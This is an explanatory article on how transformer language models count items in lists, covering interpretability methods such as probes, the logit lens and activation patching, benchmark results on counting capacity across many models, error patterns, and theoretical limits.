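# How large language models count entities and pick the majority class, and where their internal counts fail

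## How a transformer reads a list and how researchers look inside it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. They can write working programs, and they still miscount things that sit in plain view in the prompt. Research on counting asks what happens inside a model between reading a list and stating a number: whether anything forms there that deserves the name of a count, and whether the answer depends on it. A small prompt is enough to lay out the machinery:

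> cat dog cat cat dog. How many cats? Which animal appears more often?

The answers are 3 and cat. Most current models can handle a list this short, but errors appear with longer lists. The example has only five words so that a reader can follow it by hand.

### Three tasks in one list

Besides the two questions in the prompt, we could ask how many animals the list contains in total. The answer is 5, regardless of which animals they are. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, call this task list cardinality and define it as the number of whitespace-separated items inside a pair of brackets. Counting one kind of animal seems harder, since the model has to separate cats from dogs before it can arrive at 3. Naming the majority class, the category with the most members, requires a word instead of a number.

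Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, give formal versions of the last two. Their Query Count is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i = x_n],$$

the number of tokens in the sequence that match the final one. The final token serves as the query and counts itself, so "cat dog cat cat dog cat" has the answer 4. Their Most Frequent Element is $\max_z c_z$, where $c_z$ is the number of times token $z$ occurs. For the five-word list that is 3, the size of the largest group and not its name. The gap between the two versions is worth keeping in mind. A model could name the winner from the margin alone (cats minus dogs is +1) without ever holding a 3 or a 2.

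A homogeneous list repeats the same item, so counting everything and counting one kind are the same task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, choose such lists because every item adds one to the total, and the total can't be read from any single item.

### From words to a next-token score

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. "Cat" is usually one token, but longer or rarer words often take several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A network that counted tokens would therefore get the number of words wrong in a list with such words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting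 Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, guards against this by checking that each test list has as many tokens as words.

The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. If every "cat" in the list is the same token, they all start with the same embedding, and only information about position distinguishes them. Some transformers add a position vector to the embedding, while many recent ones introduce position during the attention step instead.

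Each token position keeps one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working side by side. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one head at position $i$ computes

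$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks those vectors up to position $i$, and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The learned matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much the head attends to each position, and $W_{OV}$ determines what information it takes from those positions. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average. If a head at the end of the prompt spreads its weight evenly over the five animals, its output is three fifths of the "cat" contribution plus two fifths of the "dog" contribution. If the list is repeated, giving six cats and four dogs, the output is the same, ignoring the effects of position. The average preserves the proportions but loses the total. Whether the rest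 of the network can recover the total depends on what the architecture can compute.

The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. In the example prompt, the question comes after the list, so nothing the model computes at the third "cat" can depend on which animal the user will ask about. Any tally kept along the list would have to cover both animals. Venkatesh's prompts instead name the word to count before the list begins, so the list positions can already reflect the question.

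The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix. At the last position, it can transform what attention has brought there, but it cannot itself retrieve information from the "cat" at the start of the list.

Because the attention and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, the final vector at the last position is the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output at that position. After a rescaling step, the output head, also called the unembedding, multiplies this vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The product with each column is that token's logit, or raw score, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit for "3" therefore measures how far the final vector points along the column for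 "3". A count stored at right angles to all the number columns would add nothing to any number's logit, even if it were stored precisely.

The model then outputs a token, often the one with the highest score, appends it to the text and runs again. When it answers the second question in the example, its own "3" is therefore part of the input. In counting experiments, researchers usually pose one question at a time and ask for a direct answer, which is a number with no written steps before it.

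### Reading the activations

An activation is the vector held at one layer and one position. To find out whether a 3 is present in any of them, researchers most often turn to a linear probe. They write many variants of the prompt with different numbers of cats, run the model on each, and save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Ait Hou and colleagues, for example, use 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words and save the vector at the point where the answer is due. A linear regression then estimates the true count from the saved vector $h$:

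$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The language model stays frozen; only $w$ and $b$ adjust. With thousands of coefficients and a few hundred examples, ordinary least squares could reproduce the training counts perfectly and still have found nothing. Ridge regression reduces that danger with a penalty on large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who looked for latitudes and dates where the counting studies look for counts, give the formula and its exact solution. For counts it reads

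$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \|c - Aw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}c,$$

where $A$ has one row of activations per prompt, $c$ lists the true counts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The constant $b$ drops out once one subtracts the means.) Testing on prompts left out of the fit supplies the other safeguard. Venkatesh takes this to its limit, fitting on all prompts but one and predicting the one left over, for each prompt in turn.

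Two scores are in common use. The first is the share of variance in the true count that the predictions explain,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. On held-out prompts the score can go negative, which means that guessing the mean would have done better. For the second score, rounded accuracy, one rounds each prediction to a whole number and reports how often it matches the true count exactly. The two can come far apart. Take one list of each length from 1 to 100 and a probe that misses every count by 0.6. Its $R^2$ is above 0.999, and its rounded accuracy is zero. A high $R^2$ over a wide range shows that the activations track magnitude, which is less than showing that they distinguish 23 from 24.

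The source of the vector also matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, fits some probes to the vector at the last token and others to the average of the vectors at every mention of the counted animal, which here would be the first, third and fourth words. The researcher computes that average, and it exists at no single place in the network. The output head uses only the vector at the last position.

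A successful probe shows that the count can be recovered from the activations using labelled examples, but not that the model uses the count, in the sense that changing it would change the answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this gap to the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its score does not depend on what the model goes on to predict. In the example, the number of dogs may well be readable at the last position even though "How many cats?" does not call for it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the count, such as the length of the list. A failed linear probe is inconclusive too, since the network could encode the number in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

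The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output head directly to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the later layers. Using it on every layer at the end of "How many cats?" gives a sequence of provisional answers. The top-ranked token might be an unrelated word in the early layers, then "3", then perhaps "2" in the last few layers. Because number tokens may rank low in the early layers, Venkatesh and Garcia both compare only numbers (1 to 19 and 1 to 20, respectively).

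If "3" ranks first at one layer and "2" ranks first at the last, the scores changed somewhere in between, and the researcher can examine those layers. But the lens detects only information that already lies along the vocabulary columns. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token, and that a token ranked first midway may not remain first at the output. A probe can therefore detect a count that the lens misses, because the probe learns its own direction. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to make the intermediate readings more reliable, but this reintroduces fitted weights.

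### Changing the activations

To show that a model uses a count, researchers have to intervene on its activations. One method, activation patching, needs two prompts that differ as little as possible. For example, the source could be "cat dog cat cat dog" and the target "cat dog dog cat dog", each followed by "How many cats?" The right answers are 3 and 2. The same pair works for the majority question, since the answer changes from cat to dog while the total stays at 5. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the target with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the corresponding one from the source run. If the answer moves from 2 towards 3, that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the prompts. Researchers often measure the shift as the change in the logit of "3" minus the logit of "2", which detects shifts too small to change the answer.

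Patching at either end of the network gives predictable results. Patching the third word before the first layer has the same effect as retyping it. Patching the last position after the final layer copies the finished answer, which could be just the token "3" with no representation of quantity. Patching between these ends is more informative. For example, the fifth word is "dog" in both prompts. If the model keeps a running count as it reads the list, its mid-layer activation at that word should differ between the runs, and transplanting it should change the answer. If the model instead attends back to all the animals once it reaches the question, the transplant should have very little effect. Dai and Fan use a similar test, replacing the internal states of the last few items with those from a list of a different length.

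A cruder version, ablation, replaces a component's output with zeros or with an average over many prompts to test whether the answer depended on it. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros can push the network into states that no real text produces, so some of the damage after ablation may come from the unnatural state rather than the loss of the component. They also caution that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the component did not contribute.

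Patching a whole vector moves everything in it, the count included. Steering is narrower: the researcher adds a multiple of one chosen direction to the residual stream and leaves the rest alone. The direction may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation for three-cat prompts from the average for four-cat prompts. With a probe the dose can be exact. Replacing $h$ by

$$h' = h + \frac{k}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

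raises the probe's estimate by exactly $k$. If the model then answers 4 for $k=1$ and 5 for $k=2$, and random directions of the same length have no such effect, the direction has a hold on the answer. One can also combine the two interventions and transplant only the component along $w$ from the source run into the target run, which keeps the edit within the range of values that real prompts produce.

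An edit that doesn't change the answer is harder to interpret. The probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one later layers use, or the edit may have come too late, at a position or depth where the answer had already formed. Dai and Fan therefore try edits both at the final token and across the item positions. A successful edit shows only that the direction can change the answer, since a strong enough edit may do so by a route that ordinary inputs never take.

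### Four explanations for a wrong count

Suppose the list grows to 40 animals, 23 of them cats, and a model answers 20. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such errors.

One view is that the architecture and the input prevent the model from ever forming an exact count, such as 23. Tokenization may obscure the units to be counted, attention averages where counting needs a sum, and token vectors of limited size interfere with one another. Yehudai and colleagues develop this view mathematically.

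According to another account, the model does keep a running count and updates it with each item, but the mechanism has limited capacity and fails beyond a certain length. Dai and Fan measure where exact counting ends with a model's "counting capacity", the sequence length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not.

Ait Hou and colleagues, Venkatesh and Garcia attribute the error to a readout failure. In their account, the 23 is still readable late in the network, but the last layers or the output head fail to turn it into the right token.

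The remaining explanation is that the count itself becomes less precise as it grows. The model would hold an approximate magnitude, with neighbouring values overlapping more as they get larger. This fits a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 20 to 23 is about a third of the distance from 2 to 3. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) use such a scale, taken from the psychology of human number perception, to describe how models judge the similarity of written numerals. This explanation extends the idea to quantities that a model has to count itself.

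## How far language models count before they fail

All four explanations have to account for how long a list a model can count, how its accuracy falls beyond that length, and which wrong numbers it then gives. Most of these facts come from two 2026 studies. Dai and Fan ran one very simple test on 205 models, and Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of words.

### Counting identical letters

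Dai and Fan asked models how many times "a" occurs in a sequence like "a, a, a, a, a" and told them to reply with a single integer. They started at one letter and added one at a time, asking once at each length and accepting only the exact number. The models had no tools, so they could not run code to count. Each scan stopped once the model was clearly wrong more often than right, or at 3,000 letters, a limit no model came near.

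Each scan yields a row of right and wrong answers. The length of the first mistake might seem the natural way to summarise it, but in 284 of the 296 scans the model still gave an exact answer at some greater length. (Models with a reasoning switch appear twice, once in each setting, which is why 205 models give 296 scans.) The first mistake is usually just a slip. Dai and Fan instead search for the best place to cut the row in two, with one rate of exact answers before the cut and another after it. Suppose a row covers $n$ lengths, and the model is right at $c_1$ of the first $k$ and $c_2$ of the rest. At its own observed rate, a stretch of $m$ lengths with $c$ exact answers has the log-likelihood

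$$L(c, m) = c \ln\frac{c}{m} + (m-c)\ln\frac{m-c}{m}.$$

The score of a cut after length $k$ is the sum of the scores of its two sides, $\ell(k) = L(c_1, k) + L(c_2, n-k)$. The counting capacity is the $k$ with the highest score, provided that the model is right more than half the time before the cut and less than half the time after it.

For example, a model might be right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and at 3 of the next 50. A cut at 50 gives $\ell = -19.7$, while a single rate of 51% for the whole row gives $-69.3$, so the cut improves $\ell$ by about 50. Dai and Fan declare a boundary only if the improvement exceeds $\ln n$ (here 4.6), which keeps one stray error near the end from splitting a row. The median improvement in the real scans was 40.

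A model is very unlikely to reach a high capacity by estimating alone, even if its estimates are close. Suppose that it guesses independently at each length and gives the exact number with probability $q < \tfrac12$. The chance that it is right at more than half of $k$ lengths is then at most $(4q(1-q))^{k/2}$. If the model could always narrow the answer to four candidates and picked one at random ($q = \tfrac14$), it would have less than one chance in a thousand of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

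The median capacity is 50 letters. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the lowest capacity, at two letters. Claude Opus 4 has the highest, at 627 with reasoning on and 580 with it off. Claude Fable 5 reaches 317, and Claude Sonnet 5 reaches 89 with reasoning and 92 without. Some scans ended because the model ran out of output tokens, so they give only a lower bound. The other 256 scans all ended in wrong answers. The median model loses count after only 0.045% of its context window, the maximum input it can take.

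Accuracy drops steeply at the boundary. The two-rate fit assumes a step, so Dai and Fan checked the width of the drop separately by scanning ten models five more times each. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 letters and at most 20% at 345. For the typical model, the drop spans about a tenth of the capacity. GPT-5.6 Sol had the most gradual drop of the ten, from 80% to 20% between 93 and 134 letters.

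Repeat scans of a model give roughly the same boundary, although individual answers near it vary. In nine of the ten models, the standard deviation across repeat scans was 6% of capacity or less. But these scans started close to the known boundary, and scans that started at short lengths varied more. A single scan can differ by 20 to 30% from others of the same model, so a difference like 94 against 105 between two models means very little.

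Other tests seem to show a more gradual decline. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested seven models on lists of 10 to 100 letters or words and found that errors grew with list length. But it used only lengths that were multiples of ten, and at that spacing a drop over ten items is hard to distinguish from a gradual decline. Averaging over models also hides sharp drops, because drops at different lengths average out to a gradual decline. Since every correct answer was a multiple of ten, the test also favored models that tend to guess round numbers.

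### Newer models often count no further

Capacity has grown slowly. In Dai and Fan's scans, median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. They report that it rose 1.6-fold from 2023 to 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold, from 12,288 tokens to a million. That comparison depends heavily on 2023, for which they have only four models. Starting from 2024, with 22 models, capacity doubles and the context window grows about eightfold, so capacity still lags, but by much less.

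Some model lines also have large drops in capacity that the medians don't show. The table gives capacities from the catalogue, with reasoning off where the catalogue lists both settings.

| Model line | Capacity by release |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4: 580; 4.5: 580; 4.6: 618; 4.7: 158; 4.8: 133; 5: 179 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4: 382; 4.5: 364; 4.6: 320; 5: 92 |
| GPT | 4o: 50; 4.1: 54; 5: 101; 5.4: 208; 5.5: 105; 5.6 Sol: 94 |
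| Gemini Flash | 2.5: 102; 3 preview: 445; 3.5: 298; 3.6: 347; 3.7: 352 |
| Grok | 4.20: 84; 4.3: 100; 4.5: 140; 4.6: 226 |
| Kimi | K2: 76; K2.5: 72; K2.6: 76; K3: 54 |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the capacity fell by three quarters, far more than it varies between repeat scans. Over the same releases, the Opus line improved on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles, so the capacity does not rise automatically as models improve at other things. Dai and Fan argue that Anthropic had not simply begun to serve a smaller model, because the price stayed the same. But price is indirect evidence of size, and they offer no other explanation for the drop.

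Larger models do seem to have higher capacity. Among the 103 models with a published parameter count, capacity has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the total number of parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the number in use doesn't improve the prediction once the total is known. Dai and Fan also compared capacity with 66 public benchmarks. The time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group, stood out. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Its correlation with capacity is 0.74 after adjustment for general capability. However, that figure is based on 24 models, and the uncertainty range for how much capacity improves a prediction of the time horizon includes zero.

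The paper's first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, came out in May 2026 with just over a hundred model variants and a different definition of capacity. It gave each model 16 sequences of random length within a range and moved to longer ones as long as the error stayed below 5%. An answer could therefore pass without being exact, and capacities from the two versions are not comparable. The latest date in any model name in the current catalogue is 13 August 2026, so the catalogue lacks models released since then.

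### Wrong by exactly a hundred

When a list has more items than a model can count, its wrong answers are spread unevenly around the true count. Many are off by a fixed amount, usually one to five items, but often 50 or 100 on longer lists. Others are a round number that the model tends to repeat regardless of the list's length.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case, with 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary exactly 100 too low. Dai and Fan suspected that the model might be dropping a hundred while writing a multi-digit number, so they asked for the answer in other formats. When the model answered in English words, 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low (it answered "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 letters), and when it spaced the digits apart, 42 of 58 were. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, far beyond its capacity of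 352.

Gemini 3.7 Flash gets the last digit right and the hundreds wrong, which is unexpected because a model with only a rough idea of the total should get the last digit wrong first. But it typically produces about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so the error could have occurred there. No model that answers immediately has been given the same test at these lengths. Gemma 4 26B does answer immediately, and 11 of its 49 errors were exactly ten too low, a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

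Copying breaks down similarly. Dai and Fan told two models to copy the sequence of letters into a tool call, which requires no number. The model with a counting capacity of 352 copied perfectly up to 420 letters, but beyond that it left out blocks and ended up 50 to 200 letters short. The other model, with a capacity of only 89, copied perfectly up to 448 letters and then repeated material. Part of the difficulty may therefore be keeping one's place in a long run of identical items. It can't be the whole difficulty, because the second model copied sequences five times as long as those it could count.

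A model's counting errors are regular enough to identify it. When Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered access to several Claude models, all eight model names they scanned had nearly the same capacity, between 460 and 480, and made the same errors at 365, 470, 480 and 490 letters. The reseller later confirmed that all eight were the same model. Ait Hou and colleagues found something similar with much shorter lists. Given 40 wrong answers from one of seven models, a classifier could identify the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. If the input alone caused the errors, they would probably be more alike across models.

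### Changing the letter or the separator

How far a language model can count depends on how the items are written. Claude Sonnet 5 counts 89 letters when commas separate them, but only 19 when the separator is a section sign (§). A person who can count to 89 can do so with any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 such encodings, and the table shows the capacities of five of the models. The first four encodings in the table use commas and change the symbol, and the last two keep the letter "a" and change the separator.

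| Model | a | x | α | 汉 | a, with spaces | a, with § |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 288 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 246 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 85 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 32 | 41 | 32 | 11 | 17 |

Differences between encodings in the number of tokens per item explain only about 1% of the variation in counting capacity within a model. For one model, using the section sign adds a tenth of a token per item but reduces its counting capacity by three quarters. The way these models count is tied to the particular symbols in the text.

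Even so, most models keep roughly the same rank under every encoding. Dai and Fan attribute 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity to the model, 6% to the encoding, and the rest to noise and the interaction between the two. The encoding's share looks small because the 16 models differ so much, with typical capacities ranging from 12 to 295. In a second group of six open models, where the highest typical capacity is less than three times the lowest, the model accounts for 39% of the variance and the encoding for 30%.

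Models also have different limits when they count dots in pictures, which is a more drastic change of encoding. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measures roughly how many dots a model can count with 80% accuracy. The figure is 3 for Grok 4.20 and 7 for GPT-5 mini, while the two strongest Gemini models are still near 80% at 60 dots. The order of Grok 4.20 and GPT-5 mini reverses in Dai and Fan's text test, where their limits are 84 and 60, so a model's limit in one medium doesn't reliably predict its limit in the other.

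### Short lists of different words

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models much shorter lists, of 3 to 15 items in brackets, and asked how many items each list contained. They made 20 lists of each length in each of five conditions: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several, and random strings such as "7nyh5". Every model received the same 1,300 prompts. The models were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 27B, OLMo 2 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, and a version of Qwen 32B trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

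These models failed early. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on lists of common words for five of them.

| Items in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85 | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
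| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen 32B correctly counts all 20 of the 10-item lists but only one of the 20 lists with 11 items, and it answers 12 for almost all the others. Its accuracy recovers at 12 items and drops again at 13, and at 15 it tends to answer 14, so there is no single length at which it stops being able to count. Its accuracy also depends on the type of item. With random strings, it is right on 55% of 11-item lists, 95% of 13-item lists and 90% of 15-item lists.

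To compare models, Ait Hou and colleagues subtract the average accuracy at 11, 13 and 15 items from the average at 10, 12 and 14, over all five conditions. The gap is 40 percentage points for Qwen 32B, about the same for its reasoning version, and 36 for Qwen 14B. They put Gemma 27B, with a gap of 24 points, in the same class. The detailed results make that grouping less certain, because most of Gemma's gap comes from lists of exactly ten items and 10 is also its most common wrong answer, so the model may just be biased toward answering 10.

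OLMo clearly has default answers of this kind. It shows no reliable difference between odd and even lengths, and a quarter of all its wrong answers are 11. A default answer is sometimes right by luck, which explains why OLMo gets 85% of 11-item lists of random strings right, but only 25% of those with ten items and none of those with 13. Llama 70B mostly undercounts, with 99% of its errors on common words being too low, but so are 95% of OLMo's errors, so these categories overlap. They also do not hold for whole model families. The smaller Gemma 2 9B settles on one mid-range number for longer lists and does better on odd lengths than on even ones.

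Qwen's bias toward even numbers persisted across three paraphrases of the question and in a version that asked how many arguments the model would pass to a software tool. When the list appeared inside a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, Qwen 32B did badly on even lengths too, with 13% correct.

These are all older models, and newer ones do better on short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on lists of up to 20 items. It was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. This fits the catalogue, where the 9-billion-parameter model has a capacity of 35 identical letters, more than the number of items in the test's longest lists.

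### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Ait Hou and colleagues compared the two stages to see when the habits appear. In Qwen, the preference for even numbers already appears in the base models, and post-training strengthens it. On common words, the gap between even and odd lengths grows from 47 to 77 points in the 32B model and from 22 to 53 in the 14B model. Post-training also raises the share of the 32B model's wrong answers that are 8, 12 or 14 from 45% to 72%.

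OLMo starts to favour one wrong answer later, during post-training. When the base model is wrong, it tends to answer 5, 6 or 4, and only 7% of its errors fall on the mid-range number that later dominates. That share rises to 17% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 28% in the final model. The share after the first stage of post-training is unknown, because that checkpoint almost always refused to give a number and could not be scored.

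*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that language models count less accurately when the right answer is a number that people rarely write. Training a model to predict text can bias it towards common numbers when its count is uncertain, which would explain the round values in Dai and Fan's scans.

It explains the short lists less well. Ait Hou and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training data. Over all lengths, accuracy was higher for more frequent numbers (a correlation of 0.66). But small numbers are both common and easy to count to, and the correlation disappears (−0.12) from 8 upwards, where most of the errors are. Ait Hou and colleagues also searched the preferred and rejected answers used in post-training and found no excess of the number OLMo gives most often. It is still unknown what in the training made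 OLMo give that number so often.

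## The view that the architecture and the input limit counting

The argument that a model never forms an exact count rests on proofs about idealised networks, experiments on small transformers trained only to count, and tests that vary how a list is presented to a full-size model.

### From proportions to totals

An attention head that attends evenly to a list of animals passes on the share that are cats, not the number of cats. Three cats among 12 animals and four among 16 both give 0.25. That value is enough to tell whether cats make up more than a fifth of the list, but not how many there are.

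One extra token repairs this. Many language models put a start token at the beginning of every input, and it occurs only once. If a head attends evenly to the start token and 12 animals, each gets a weight of 1/13. The output then has a cat component of 3/13 and a start component of 1/13, and their ratio is the count:

$$\frac{3/13}{1/13} = 3, \qquad \frac{4/17}{1/17} = 4.$$

As the list grows, the start token's share shrinks at the same rate as any single item's share, so it works as a unit of measurement. Yehudai and colleagues point out that position information can also serve this purpose, even if it only marks the last position.

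A model needs some such signal to count a homogeneous list. If all the list's vectors are identical, any weighted average of them is that same vector, however long the list is. The causal mask doesn't help, because the tenth "a" averages ten copies of the vector and the eleventh averages eleven, which gives the same result.

The network can use the ratio without dividing. To test whether there are more than three cats, it can subtract three times the start component from the cat component and check whether the result is positive. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) take this idea much further in *The Counting Power of Transformers*. Their networks use an end marker instead of a start token, have no position information and can work with perfectly even attention. In a text of $n$ items plus the marker, each count $x$ becomes $x/(n+1)$, and dividing both sides of a comparison by $n+1$ does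 not change which is larger.

These networks can also multiply counts. To multiply the share of cats by the share of dogs, the network sets the share of cats to zero at every position that doesn't hold a dog, then averages over the whole text. By repeating this step, the network can compute any polynomial in the counts. It can therefore check conditions such as "the number of dogs is at most the square of the number of cats", or "exactly seven cats", which combines "at least seven" and "at most seven".

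Sälzer and colleagues also trained small transformers on five conditions of the first kind, with powers from one to five. The transformers were right 99% of the time on strings of up to 500 letters and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000. So training can produce comparisons of counts that still work on longer inputs. But these are yes-or-no questions, and a rough count is enough to answer them unless the string is close to the boundary. Being exact also gets harder as the input gets longer, because one more cat changes the value in the "more than three" test by about 1/13 in a list of 12 but only about 1/1,001 in a list of 1,000.

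### Two ways to build a counter

Yehudai and colleagues, who first circulated their work in 2024 and published it in August 2026, studied how large a transformer has to be to give the count itself. Their answer depends on the dimension $d$ of the vectors, the length $n$ of the sequence and the size $m$ of the vocabulary. In their main task, Query Count, the model counts the tokens that match the last one.

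Their first construction, a histogram, gives each word its own direction at right angles to all the others, so it requires $d \ge m$. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), the vectors for "cat dog cat cat dog" add up to (3, 2), the count of each word. Attention computes the average, (0.6, 0.4), so the network also needs the sequence length to recover the counts.

The MLP then has to pick out the right entry. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) show in *Counting in Small Transformers* how it can do so in almost the same task. The residual stream adds the query's own vector to the average, which gives (1.6, 0.4) if the query is "cat". Each hidden neuron subtracts 1 from one entry and replaces a negative result with zero, leaving (0.6, 0). They call this inventory-based counting because the MLP needs a neuron for every word in the vocabulary.

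If the vocabulary is larger than the dimension, some directions must overlap, and copies of one word leak into the count of another. For vectors of length 1, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible overlap between the most similar pair:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 150{,}000$, roughly the values for Qwen3-8B, this is 0.0154, so 33 copies of one word can shift the reading for the other by more than 0.5, which is enough to change the rounded count. In a list of many different words, overlaps of opposite sign can partly cancel. Overlap between words also does little to explain the failures on Dai and Fan's sequences, which contain only the letter "a" and commas.

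The second construction, CountAttend, needs no table. The last token gives a high attention score $s$ to tokens that match it and a score of 0 to the rest. With $c$ matches among $n$ tokens, each match gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{s}}{c\,e^{s} + (n-c)} = \frac{1}{c + (n-c)\,e^{-s}} \approx \frac{1}{c}.$$

Only the last position carries a special tag, so the tag reaches the output with a strength of about $1/c$. The last token serves the same purpose as the start token. With $s = 5$ and three matches among 12 tokens, inverting the weight gives 3.06, which rounds to 3. With three matches among 1,000 tokens, it gives 9.7, because the small weights on the other 997 add up. The scores therefore have to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the count accurate.

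The model must then convert $1/c$ back into $c$. Yehudai and colleagues prove that an MLP that returns the count as a single value needs a number of neurons proportional to $n$, because the MLP must approximate a curve with straight segments. They conclude that a transformer of fixed size cannot count arbitrarily long lists in this way.

But a language model's output head scores each number token separately instead of returning a single value. Suppose the head receives $z = 1/c$ and gives the number $k$ the score $\ln k - kz$. The correct count, $k = c$, then gets the highest score without a wide MLP. Its lead over the next number is about $1/(2c^2)$, which is 0.005 for a count of 10 and 0.00005 for a count of 100, so the difficulty is numerical precision rather than the number of neurons.

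The networks of Behrens and colleagues also score each possible count separately, and a single hidden neuron can be enough if there is a start token. The researchers call this relation-based counting because attention compares the tokens with one another directly. It needs only $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil + 2$ dimensions for a vocabulary of size $m$, so a vocabulary of 150,000 needs 20 dimensions, compared with 150,000 for the histogram. But the attention scores must be large enough to tell very similar vectors apart, and they must grow with sequence length.

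### A lower bound and its reach

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound that is meant to hold for any construction. For a transformer $T$ with $L$ layers, there is a sequence $\mathbf{x}$ of length $N+1$ for which

$$|T(\mathbf{x}) - y| \;\ge\; \frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L \cdot R}{m^{1/d} - 1}.$$

Here $y$ is the true count and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. $K_1$ limits how much a head's value matrix can stretch a vector, $K_2$ limits how much an MLP can magnify the difference between two inputs, and $R$ is the length of the longest embedding. As before, $m$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ the dimension.

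The proof uses $N$ copies of one word followed by a query. The right answer changes by $N$ depending on whether the query is the same word or a different one. Next comes a packing argument. If all $m$ embeddings are at least $\delta$ apart, then balls of radius $\delta/2$ around them do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius $R + \delta/2$. Comparing volumes gives

$$m\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{d} \le \left(R + \frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \frac{2R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

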